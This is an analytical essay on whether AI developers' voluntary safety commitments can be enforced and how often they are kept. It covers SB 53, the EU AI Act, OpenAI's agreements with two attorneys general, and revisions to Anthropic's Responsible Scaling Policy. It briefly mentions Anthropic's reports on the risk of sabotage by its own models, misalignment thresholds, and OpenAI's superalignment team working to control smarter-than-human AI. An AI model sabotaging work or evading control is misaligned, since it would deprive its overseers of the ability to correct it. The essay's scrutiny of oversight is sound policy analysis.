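Anthropic's and OpenAI's status as public benefit corporations does little to help outsiders enforce a commitment. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance profit with public purpose. They need 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Now that Anthropic is listed, many investment funds could meet this condition, but they would also have to show that the directors were uninformed, had a conflict of interest, or made a choice that no sensible person would approve. Dorff and Whitmer (2025), in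 *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, point out that the law permits a board to choose profit over purpose. Nobody seems to have won such a case against an AI developer. Meta isn't a public benefit corporation, so this duty doesn't apply to it.

### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI has also made promises to public officials. State attorneys general supervise charities, including the one that owned OpenAI's business. When OpenAI wanted to restructure in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have gone to court to stop it. They agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions, set out in a memorandum with California and a statement from Delaware.

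Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with OpenAI's original plan, which would have made the nonprofit a separate philanthropy with a minority stake. The main concessions fall into five groups.

| Subject | What OpenAI conceded |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The company has the same mission as the nonprofit, must consider only that mission on safety and security, and adopts the OpenAI Charter as its principles |
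| Control | The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them; it must approve any sale of the company, change of mission or weakening of its special shares |
| Safety | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release; OpenAI must keep working to reduce risks to teenagers and others |
| Independence | Most company directors are independent; the committee's chair and, within a year, one more director sit only on the nonprofit's board; directors on both boards have yearly training in their duties |
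| Oversight | The company publishes a yearly report, gives the nonprofit staff and resources, meets officials regularly, and gives 21 days' notice of certain major changes |

OpenAI also agreed to keep its headquarters and charitable assets in California. The attorneys general can hire experts at OpenAI's expense to examine the major changes. Senior company executives must be available to meet with the attorneys general's offices at least quarterly, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year.

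Only the two attorneys general can readily enforce the agreements. If OpenAI released the model in the example, they could ask whether the committee had seen the 12 per cent result and why it had not intervened. Before a court could order OpenAI to comply, they would have to show that it had broken a particular term or that the nonprofit's directors had neglected the mission, for example by approving the release for commercial reasons. Motives are hard to prove, but officials can ask about a release at regular meetings, long before they need a subpoena.

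The concessions have weak points. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The campaigners note that OpenAI would have to put this promise in its certificate of incorporation to make it legally binding, and has not done so. Investors can also vote out up to a third of the company's directors in any 12 months. The nonprofit received the right to more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The campaigners worry that this gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed, which could affect the committee's judgement about releases.

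In September 2026 the campaigners assessed 20 provisions one by one. They rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed that it was complying with another eight, because no contrary evidence was public. It was too early to judge two, they were uncertain about one, and they rated OpenAI only partly compliant on protecting teenagers. They listed the remaining three as potentially broken:

- The Hugging Face attack and other incidents cast doubt on whether the company considers only its mission when it makes safety decisions.
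- The nonprofit seemed to lack the resources it was due and had no chief executive.
- Six of the ten nonprofit directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, and five of those six also counted towards the majority of independent directors that the company's board must have.

The company's own board decides whether such a tie compromises a director's independence. Release criteria raise a similar problem when executives interpret them for themselves. OpenAI had also not yet named the second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board, though it appears to have met the October deadline by appointing Paul Christiano later that month.

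The campaigners opposed the restructuring and had reason to look for faults, but they gave OpenAI credit where they could, for instance for the committee's two formal requests for delay. A bigger problem for them was that much of the evidence is private. Attorneys general can obtain it, but they are elected officials with many other duties and may decide that fighting a large local employer isn't worthwhile. California's November lawsuit names the nonprofit as well as the company, but its title page does not mention charity law. Neither state appears to have sued to enforce the agreements themselves.

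### Penalties against the gain from an early release

Suppose our developer has annual revenue of $30 billion and would make an extra $500 million in profit by releasing the model two months early. These numbers are invented. For the table, we also assume it commits three violations of each state law: breaking the framework, leaving out the result and making a false statement.

| Route | Who may act | Largest cost in the example | Used against an AI developer? |
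|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | $3 million | Complaints from a watchdog, no known penalty |
| RAISE Act | New York's attorney general | $7 million | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | $900 million, and possible recall | No known fine |
| Consumer protection | FTC, state attorneys general, some customers | $2,500 per violation in California, with no overall limit | Yes, California and Florida have sued OpenAI |
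| Securities law | Investors, SEC | Depends on the fall in the share price | No known case over a safety framework |
| Contract | Customers | Usually limited by the contract | No known case over a safety framework |
| Public benefit duty | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Probably a court order | No known case won |
| OpenAI's agreements | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Probably a court order | Monitoring, no known suit to enforce them |

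A company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 18 minutes. If California imposed all three maximum penalties, the developer would still keep more than 99 per cent of its gain. The threat of an SB 53 penalty is therefore not enough to make the developer keep its promise, even if the attorney general is certain to discover the breach. Publicity from a case might cost the developer far more than the penalty.

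The European fine of $900 million outweighs a $500 million gain only if the company thinks the chance of being fined is above about 56 per cent. The Commission rarely imposes the maximum, and its investigations of technology companies often take years. A recall would be a more serious threat because it could take away the gain, but the Commission would have to act before the next model made the old one irrelevant.

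In a consumer case, the penalty depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted each of 200,000 misled customers separately and imposed the maximum, California's penalty would reach $500 million. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of a similar order, about $302 million, against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. Securities claims could be larger. If a company worth $1 trillion lost 3 per cent of its value when the test result came out, its shareholders would lose $30 billion. But only those who bought while the misleading statement was affecting the price could recover, and settlements usually return a small fraction of the loss.

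The developer's lawyers would probably worry most about consumer and securities claims, because those laws were not designed for AI and AI companies did not lobby over their limits. Both kinds of claim depend heavily on what the company said.

### Why "we aim to" protects the developer

Suppose the framework had instead read, "We aim to keep unsafe answers below 5 per cent." The model still scores 12 per cent, and the developer still releases it.

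If a company words its commitment as an aim, the attorney general would struggle to show a breach of SB 53, because the company can have an aim and miss it. A consumer or investor would have to prove that the company never had the aim, which requires internal messages that they probably can't see before suing. Courts also treat vague statements about high standards as sales talk that no reasonable investor relies on. A contract claim would also fail, since a court cannot easily order a company to pay for falling short of an aspiration.

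Saying "We believe the model is safe" gives a company similar protection. Under a 2015 Supreme Court decision on registration documents, it can still be liable for an opinion it did not hold, or one that left out important facts about its basis. An executive who had seen the 12 per cent score might therefore face liability. But if nine of the company's ten test results were reassuring, it could probably defend the opinion.

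The tense of a statement also affects what would make it false. An investor could disprove Zuckerberg's statement that Meta "is implementing" a board structure by showing that nobody at Meta was working on one. His promise that the company "will build" a private mode is false today only if Meta does not intend to build it.

SB 53 gives developers a reason to prefer soft wording, because a firm promise now carries a legal risk that a vague one does not. The Act requires a framework to describe the company's approach to thresholds, but it doesn't require the thresholds to be strict. OpenAI, for example, describes most of its tiers for loss of control as "exploratory". That description may be honest, but it would also make a breach harder to prove. Regulators could counter this by requiring every framework to include some numerical thresholds. They could also rely more on duties that don't depend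 on the developer's wording, such as those in the European rules and public nuisance law.

### A pledge that courts would uphold

A developer that wanted to be bound could commit itself much more firmly by signing an agreement than by posting a policy on its website. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) sets out how an AI company could bind itself to give away part of any extraordinary profits. The company would sign before it knew whether it would earn such profits, when the expected cost was still low.

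The amount owed would follow a published schedule based on the company's profits as a share of world output. In the paper's illustrative version, the company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of output, 20 per cent on profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on anything above that. A company that earned $5 trillion when world output was $268 trillion would owe about $488 billion. A court could calculate this using only the company's accounts and a figure for world output.

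The paper argues that Delaware law leaves room for the pledge, despite the objection that directors may not give away shareholders' money. Companies may make reasonable charitable gifts, and courts generally defer to directors who can point to some benefit for the business, such as goodwill, better relations with governments or easier recruitment. The directors could defend the pledge more easily if they recorded these reasons when they signed it. Shareholders who bought in later would also have known about the pledge.

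A release pledge could borrow much of this design. The developer would need another party to the agreement, because courts often refuse to enforce a promise made to nobody in particular and for nothing in return. It could sign a contract with an independent foundation that agreed to run the tests. The contract would need to bind the developer's subsidiaries and any company that bought the developer, since the developer could otherwise release the model through another firm. OpenAI's framework illustrates the need to cover subsidiaries, because it makes one responsible for complying with SB 53 and another responsible in Europe.

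Any change would need the foundation's consent, so the foundation would have to be harder to buy off than the third party in Schelling's bet. A charity's directors could not properly accept payment to cancel the pledge if that harmed the charity's purpose, and an attorney general could challenge them if they did.

Choosing the remedy is harder than in the Windfall Clause, where a court orders the company to pay what it owes. The harm from a premature release would fall mostly on strangers, so the foundation would have almost no loss to claim for. The contract could set a sum in advance, but courts refuse to enforce one that is out of proportion to the likely harm. The parties might avoid this by writing the payment as a conditional gift, a donation the company must make if it releases a model that fails the test. A court could still treat the donation as a penalty. If the contract gave it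 enough notice, the foundation could also ask a judge to stop the release.

A usable clause might read: "The company will not make a model available outside the company until the foundation has certified that the model gives unsafe answers to no more than 5 per cent of the agreed questions. If the company breaks this promise, it will pay the foundation $500 million within 30 days." Either side could use the certificate and the release date to prove whether the company had complied.

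A developer that owed a fixed sum could still profit from breaking the pledge. If the lead became worth $1 billion, it could release the model, pay $500 million and keep the rest. The Windfall Clause avoids a similar problem by making the payment rise with profits. The release pledge could do the same by requiring the developer to hand over all its revenue from the model until the model passed the test.

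## How commitments are changed, and how often they have been kept

A developer that signed a release pledge with a foundation would need the foundation's consent to weaken the pledge. Developers can change their published safety frameworks much more easily, and often do. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

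### Who may change a framework

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic announced a similar rule with its first policy in 2023. The trust cannot veto a change, although it elects most of the directors who vote. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record what changed. It also keeps the old versions online, several with a marked-up comparison, so anyone can check a revision once the board has adopted it.

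OpenAI's legal department is in charge of changes to the company's Frontier Governance Framework. Several executives and the internal Safety Advisory Group may propose changes. OpenAI presents material changes "for oversight" to the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. It is unclear whether either body must approve them. OpenAI publishes a changelog and its reasons within 30 days of updating the framework.

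Google DeepMind has issued four versions of its framework since May 2024 and does not appear to give its parent company's board or any outsider a vote on changes. Zuckerberg announced that Meta's board would have the power to approve safety criteria, which presumably includes approving changes to them.

California law sets minimum requirements for all four companies. SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Act does not require the developer to give advance notice, get outside approval, convince officials that the justification is sound, or keep the old version online. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice must also keep a changelog and give the AI Office each new version within five business days.

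These rules would hardly slow down the developer whose model gave 12 per cent unsafe answers when its framework allowed 5 per cent. It could raise the limit to 15 per cent and release the model the same day. If it left the old limit on its website for the next month, the attorney general might argue that it was misleading the public, so a cautious lawyer would advise posting the new limit before the release.

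### Ways to make revision harder

A developer can make its rules harder to change without making them permanent, most simply by delaying when changes take effect. The US Constitution does this for the pay of members of Congress, which cannot change until after the next House election. Members can vote for a raise, but they may lose their seats before it takes effect. A developer could let its executives loosen a release criterion for future models but not for the one awaiting release.

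Requiring a larger majority can make a policy harder to weaken if the directors have different loyalties. The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Under a simple majority, the other three would need the vote of one trust-elected director to weaken the policy. If a change required five votes, they would need two.

Requiring outside consent constrains a company more than requiring consultation. Anthropic already requires something like outside consent when it justifies going ahead largely because other developers' models pose similar risks anyway. In that case, both the board and the trust must approve its risk report. Anthropic could extend this rule to changes in the policy by changing "in consultation with" the trust to "with the consent of" the trust.

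Rules can also make standards easier to raise than to lower. The US Clean Water Act generally forbids regulators to renew a factory's pollution permit with weaker limits. One exception is for new information that would have justified a weaker limit when the regulator issued the original permit. An AI developer that adopted this test could drop an evaluation because it turned out to measure the wrong thing, but not merely because a rival had released a model without it.

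Anthropic has adopted milder versions of this idea. It will "strive to avoid" lowering the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety work, just because it cannot meet them. If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to do so, but it has not promised to delay a model until it does.

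A duty to publish reasons is the weakest of these devices, since almost any company can write a plausible justification. But critics can quote the published reasons later. If a developer says it is loosening a rule because a rival is ahead, critics can ask why the rule stays loose after the rival falls behind.

### Four promises, before and after

The table sets earlier wording beside what replaced it.

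| Promise | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on catastrophic risk | Commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards keep the risk acceptable (May 2025) | Industry-wide safeguards recommended, but "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (2026) |
| OpenAI on risky models | "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed" (February 2025) | Models with "High" capability may ship with sufficient safeguards, which OpenAI may adjust if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones (April 2025) |
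| Google on weapons and surveillance | A list of applications it "will not pursue", including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms (2018) | Oversight in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" (February 2025) |
| OpenAI on alignment research | 20 per cent of the computing power "secured to date", over four years (July 2023) | No new wording; OpenAI disbanded the team after about ten months |

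### Anthropic's successive policies

Anthropic described its first policy as a public commitment to a framework that would "evolve over time". But many people took one of its promises to be firm. According to PC Gamer, the company had written that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

The second version of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024, kept the central promise but loosened the procedures around it. Anthropic had been testing its models every three months, and found that this pushed its teams into frequent testing when they could have been improving their methods. It now required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months of further improvements to a model. It also dropped a plan for the board to approve tests in advance, because the best tests changed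 too often. These reasons are believable, and in the same version the company added a new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a more important promise, to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it built models at the level below. Keeping it would have prevented the company from reaching a dangerous level before deciding how to recognise it. Anthropic argued that capabilities do not arrive in neat levels and that the commitment added needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it strengthened its safeguards.

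The next change came on 14 May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model that had to meet it. The standard had required Anthropic to stop all thieves except the most sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. The new version also excluded sophisticated insiders working for themselves. Anthropic said the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. Anthropic may have been right about the danger, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, drew attention to the timing of the change.

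Something similar happened in February 2026. Under the policy then in force, once a model could fully do the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks of misalignment. On 10 February Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that it was becoming difficult to be confident of this. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one. Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, which did part of what the old threshold would have required, but it no longer had to make the argument at that level.

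### The reasons for the 2026 rewrite

Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition", its best-known reason, and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. In its fuller explanation, Anthropic added that its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

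A single company might also have been unable to build the stricter safeguards. RAND considers its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable states, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes a further problem with the old policy. Reaching a threshold could force Anthropic into expensive work or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that it had reached one. Removing these requirements makes an honest declaration easier, but also less useful, because it obliges the company to do less.

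Critics mostly objected that Anthropic had let people believe the original promise was firmer than it was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One commenter replied that Anthropic employees had never told him the commitment depended on other companies adopting similar policies, only that the company would revise it as it learned more. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the change as a matter of trust and asked how far Anthropic had broken its promises.

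The commenter's distinction is important. A company that says "we will change this rule if we learn that it is wrong" has reserved the right to correct mistakes. Anthropic learned that some of its thresholds were poorly designed. But it had known from the start that its competitors might not follow, and the main argument for dropping the pause did not depend on new findings about biology or testing.

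Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite but later viewed it more favourably. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, keep it but use an exception to avoid pausing, or drop it openly and explain why. They preferred the last option, partly because relying on an exception would tempt the company to understate the risk its models added. They also valued the new risk reports, which cover some internal models and explain why the company decided to proceed.

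They thought, however, that Anthropic could have made firmer promises that didn't depend on what its rivals did. It could have committed to a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability.

They worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the reports. Meta softened its wording in April 2026, which is consistent with that concern, though it may have planned the change anyway.

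### Clauses that depend on a rival

Anthropic's old promise had always had an exception, which Williams and Freund traced through successive versions. In 2023 the exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. The exception in the second version was much broader. Anthropic might lower its standards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, though it would then press the US government to act.

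Anthropic's 2026 policy changed the starting point to roughly the company's existing protections. Anthropic promises that if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong case for safety, it will delay a model that has reached its threshold for automated research until its safeguards match theirs. It makes a similar promise for when it clearly has the lead.

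If Anthropic knew what its rivals were doing, the old exception and the new promise would often lead to the same result. If it had four rivals, each with an independent 70 per cent chance of having strong safeguards, all four would have them about 24 per cent of the time. In the other 76 per cent, the old exception would have let Anthropic lower its standards, and the new policy does not require it to raise them. The two policies differ mainly when Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals are doing, because it may now keep the lower standard where before 2026 it would have had to keep the high one.

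In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI reasoned that a careless release elsewhere would raise the danger to the world and limit what its own safeguards could achieve.

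Because OpenAI requires confirmation before lowering its standard, it keeps the stricter one when in doubt, which is an advantage over Anthropic's current approach. Critics thought the clause invited a race to the bottom, because the least careful developer could lower the standard for everyone. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than that developer may not help much. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 99 per cent of attacks and the other developer's blocked 50, OpenAI could drop to 51 per cent and still keep its promise. Only its own judgement of the overall risk would rule out such a large drop. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use of the clause.

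The rest of OpenAI's April revision is harder to classify. Two months earlier, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* had reported that OpenAI could release only models rated "medium" or below after safeguards. The new version allowed the release of models with "High" capability if the safeguards were sufficient. This may not be looser, because the old rating already took safeguards into account, so a dangerous model with good safeguards might have passed under either rule. OpenAI more clearly reduced its commitments by dropping persuasion from the risks it tracked under the framework, preferring to handle it through its rules on use. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the company had also stopped requiring tests of some fine-tuned versions of its models without listing this among the changes, and he accused it of quietly reducing its commitments.

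### Google's weapons pledge and OpenAI's computing power

Google wrote its pledge on weapons and surveillance in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that analysed drone footage. It removed the pledge in February 2025. James Manyika, a senior executive, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, justified the change by saying that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI, and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on national security.

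Human Rights Watch objected that Google, an industry leader, was abandoning its own limits when responsible leadership was most needed. Margaret Mitchell, who once helped lead Google's AI ethics team, thought the company would now probably work on technology that could kill people. Five months later, the Pentagon awarded Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The contracts suggest how much the pledge might have cost Google, though they do not show that it is building weapons. Google had kept the pledge for almost seven years, but the market for military AI was smaller for much of that time.

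OpenAI failed to keep its promise of computing power for its "superalignment" team. It announced the team in July 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team, saying it was spreading the work across its research groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* then reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and never given it anything close to the promised 20 per cent.

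Most observers concluded that OpenAI had broken the promise, but this would be hard to prove. The company promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. If it had 100 units then and 400 two years later, the promised 20 units would be only 5 per cent of the later total. OpenAI never published the starting amount. It also had four years to spend the computing power, so it could claim until July 2027 that it still intended to. A yearly minimum, with a published baseline, would have exposed a shortfall within twelve months.

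### How researchers have scored the companies

Stories of broken promises attract attention, so they may mislead readers about how often companies keep their word. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang and three colleagues, is more systematic. It covers the 15 companies that made the 2023 pledges and Apple, which joined in 2024.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They answered each question for each company using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 answers and agreed on about 76 per cent of them. The whole team settled the rest.

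The average company satisfied 53 per cent of the questions. OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Meta and Amazon each scored 67, and Apple came last with 13. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 for the eight that signed two months later. The first group may have taken the pledges more seriously, or the pledges may have described what those companies were already doing.

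Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 satisfied none of the three questions in this area, and none satisfied all three. The paper gives the average as 17 per cent in its abstract and 22.9 per cent in its results. The higher figure cannot be right, because the other five companies satisfied at most two questions each, which puts the average at 21 per cent or less.

Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92 per cent. This average is inflated because companies that made no such products passed automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84 per cent.

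Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government. The researchers found insufficient evidence that any company had supported efforts to help citizens understand AI. This would have been one of the cheapest promises to keep, so cost is not the only reason companies fall short. Some may have forgotten the less prominent promises or thought nobody would check.

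### The Seoul commitments and later scorecards

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. METR's comparison of frameworks lists 12 companies, so as many as eight of the 20 signers had produced nothing that METR counted. According to the Midas Project, which tracked the promises, xAI published a draft in time for Paris and said it would finish within three months. It missed that deadline and published the final version in August 2025.

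In Seoul, the companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below them. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 2026 policy, in which the company recommends such restraint to the whole industry but will not promise it alone. The Seoul text has no procedure for amendment or withdrawal, and Anthropic does not appear to have withdrawn. A company can therefore revise its own framework while an older, stricter joint promise remains in place.

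The timing of safety reports also causes disputes. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google had called the March release experimental, and maintained that it was keeping its commitments. OpenAI's own account of its progress lists a safety report for GPT-4o dated August 2024, three months after the model's release. Until the reports came out, people used both models without the information in them.

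More recent scorecards are broader. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, graded eight companies on their safety practices and gave none of them more than a C+. These grades do not measure whether companies keep their commitments, since a company that promised very little could keep every promise and still receive a low grade.

The most detailed assessment in 2026 was probably the campaigners' review of OpenAI's agreements with the two attorneys general. Even there, the campaigners found evidence of compliance less often than they assumed it for lack of evidence to the contrary.

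Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it could meet its Roadmap goal for internal attacks on its safeguards, and met it nearly three months early. It publishes the original wording of goals it has met or substantially changed, so readers can check whether it made them easier. But the company chooses the goals and decides whether it has met them.

### What public evidence misses

A company may have kept its promise without publishing evidence that it did. With one exception, the White House pledges did not require companies to publish what they were doing. Some of the 11 companies with no score for protecting model weights may have had good security that they preferred not to describe. Scores can also overstate compliance. Wang's team gave Meta credit for protecting children because the company worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it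 from detecting some abuse.

Scores don't measure what a promise changed. Every company in the study reported its models' capabilities, but doing so is also good advertising, so companies might have done it without the pledge. A better test would compare what companies did with what they would have done without the pledge, but outsiders rarely know what that would have been. The researchers suggested that signers report after six months on what they had changed.

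Some of the missing evidence exists inside the companies. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of its policy, and the board receives a quarterly summary. If the company confirms a breach that creates a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board and "may" tell the public. It also commissions an outside review about once a year, which covers its procedures but not whether its decisions were sound.

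Untested promises are the hardest to count. A developer that promises to stop if a model becomes too dangerous keeps that promise by default until a model does. Suppose a company makes 20 promises, only four of which ever become hard to keep, and it breaks three of those four. It can still report that it kept 85 per cent of its promises, but it kept only 25 per cent of the hard ones, which is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to rely on the next hard one.

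Very few promises by AI developers have faced such a test in public, and the results are mixed. Anthropic put real effort into building and activating its ASL-3 safeguards, but it narrowed part of the security standard first. OpenAI apparently did not deliver the computing power it had promised. Google kept its weapons pledge for years, then dropped it when the reasons to break it had grown. These cases are too few and too different to give a reliable estimate of how often developers keep such promises.

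### Correcting mistakes and avoiding costs

The people who wrote the first safety frameworks had never tested a model capable of serious harm, so some of their rules were bound to be wrong, like the sixfold safety margin that Anthropic could not measure. A company that could not change such rules would waste effort on poor tests or drop the framework.

But several of the loosest new rules came just as the old ones were about to become a burden. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before a launch, and removed a research threshold two weeks after admitting that it was hard to rule out that a model had crossed it. The timing alone does not prove bad faith, since a company learns most about a threshold when its models get close to it.

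If companies changed their commitments only to correct mistakes, they should sometimes find a rule too weak and strengthen it. Anthropic has done this. It added thresholds in 2024 and 2025, and in April 2026 it gave the trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. But most of its recent tightening concerns reports and oversight, while the commitments that could have stopped or delayed a model have mostly become weaker. In July 2026 it also narrowed its threshold for automated research. Even if AI made progress much faster than it would have been without AI, that would no longer count if the overall pace was steady or slowing. Anthropic still declared the threshold met four months later.

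Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic announced that it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also began moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work.

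A company can therefore be cautious without a rule that compels it. The delay may also have hurt Anthropic less than the argument for dropping the promise implied, since its shares closed almost 16 per cent higher that day. However, investors may have been reacting to other news, and one day's share price is weak evidence of the harm from losing a lead. The company also chose the length of the delay and the standard for ending it. It will also try waiting 14 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one, which is less than a quarter of the perhaps 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone.

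Delaying changes that weaken a policy would help to distinguish correcting a commitment from escaping it. If Anthropic could tighten its policy at once but had to give 90 days' notice before loosening it, the security change of 14 May 2025 would have taken effect on 12 August. The company would have had to protect Claude Opus 4 against sophisticated insiders for almost 12 weeks, or postpone the launch. The rewrite of February 2026 would have taken effect in late May. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers continued, had "not yet arisen", so keeping the pause promise for three more months should have put it at little disadvantage. If a new model had crossed the old research threshold in that time, the company would have had to produce the safety argument it had promised.

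Some corrections could not wait 90 days, for instance if a rule prevented an urgent security repair. The trust could have the power to approve these immediately, provided it published its reasons. The delay would mainly hinder a developer that wanted to change a rule because its next model was about to fail to meet it, since a developer that discovered a mistake early would lose almost nothing by giving notice.
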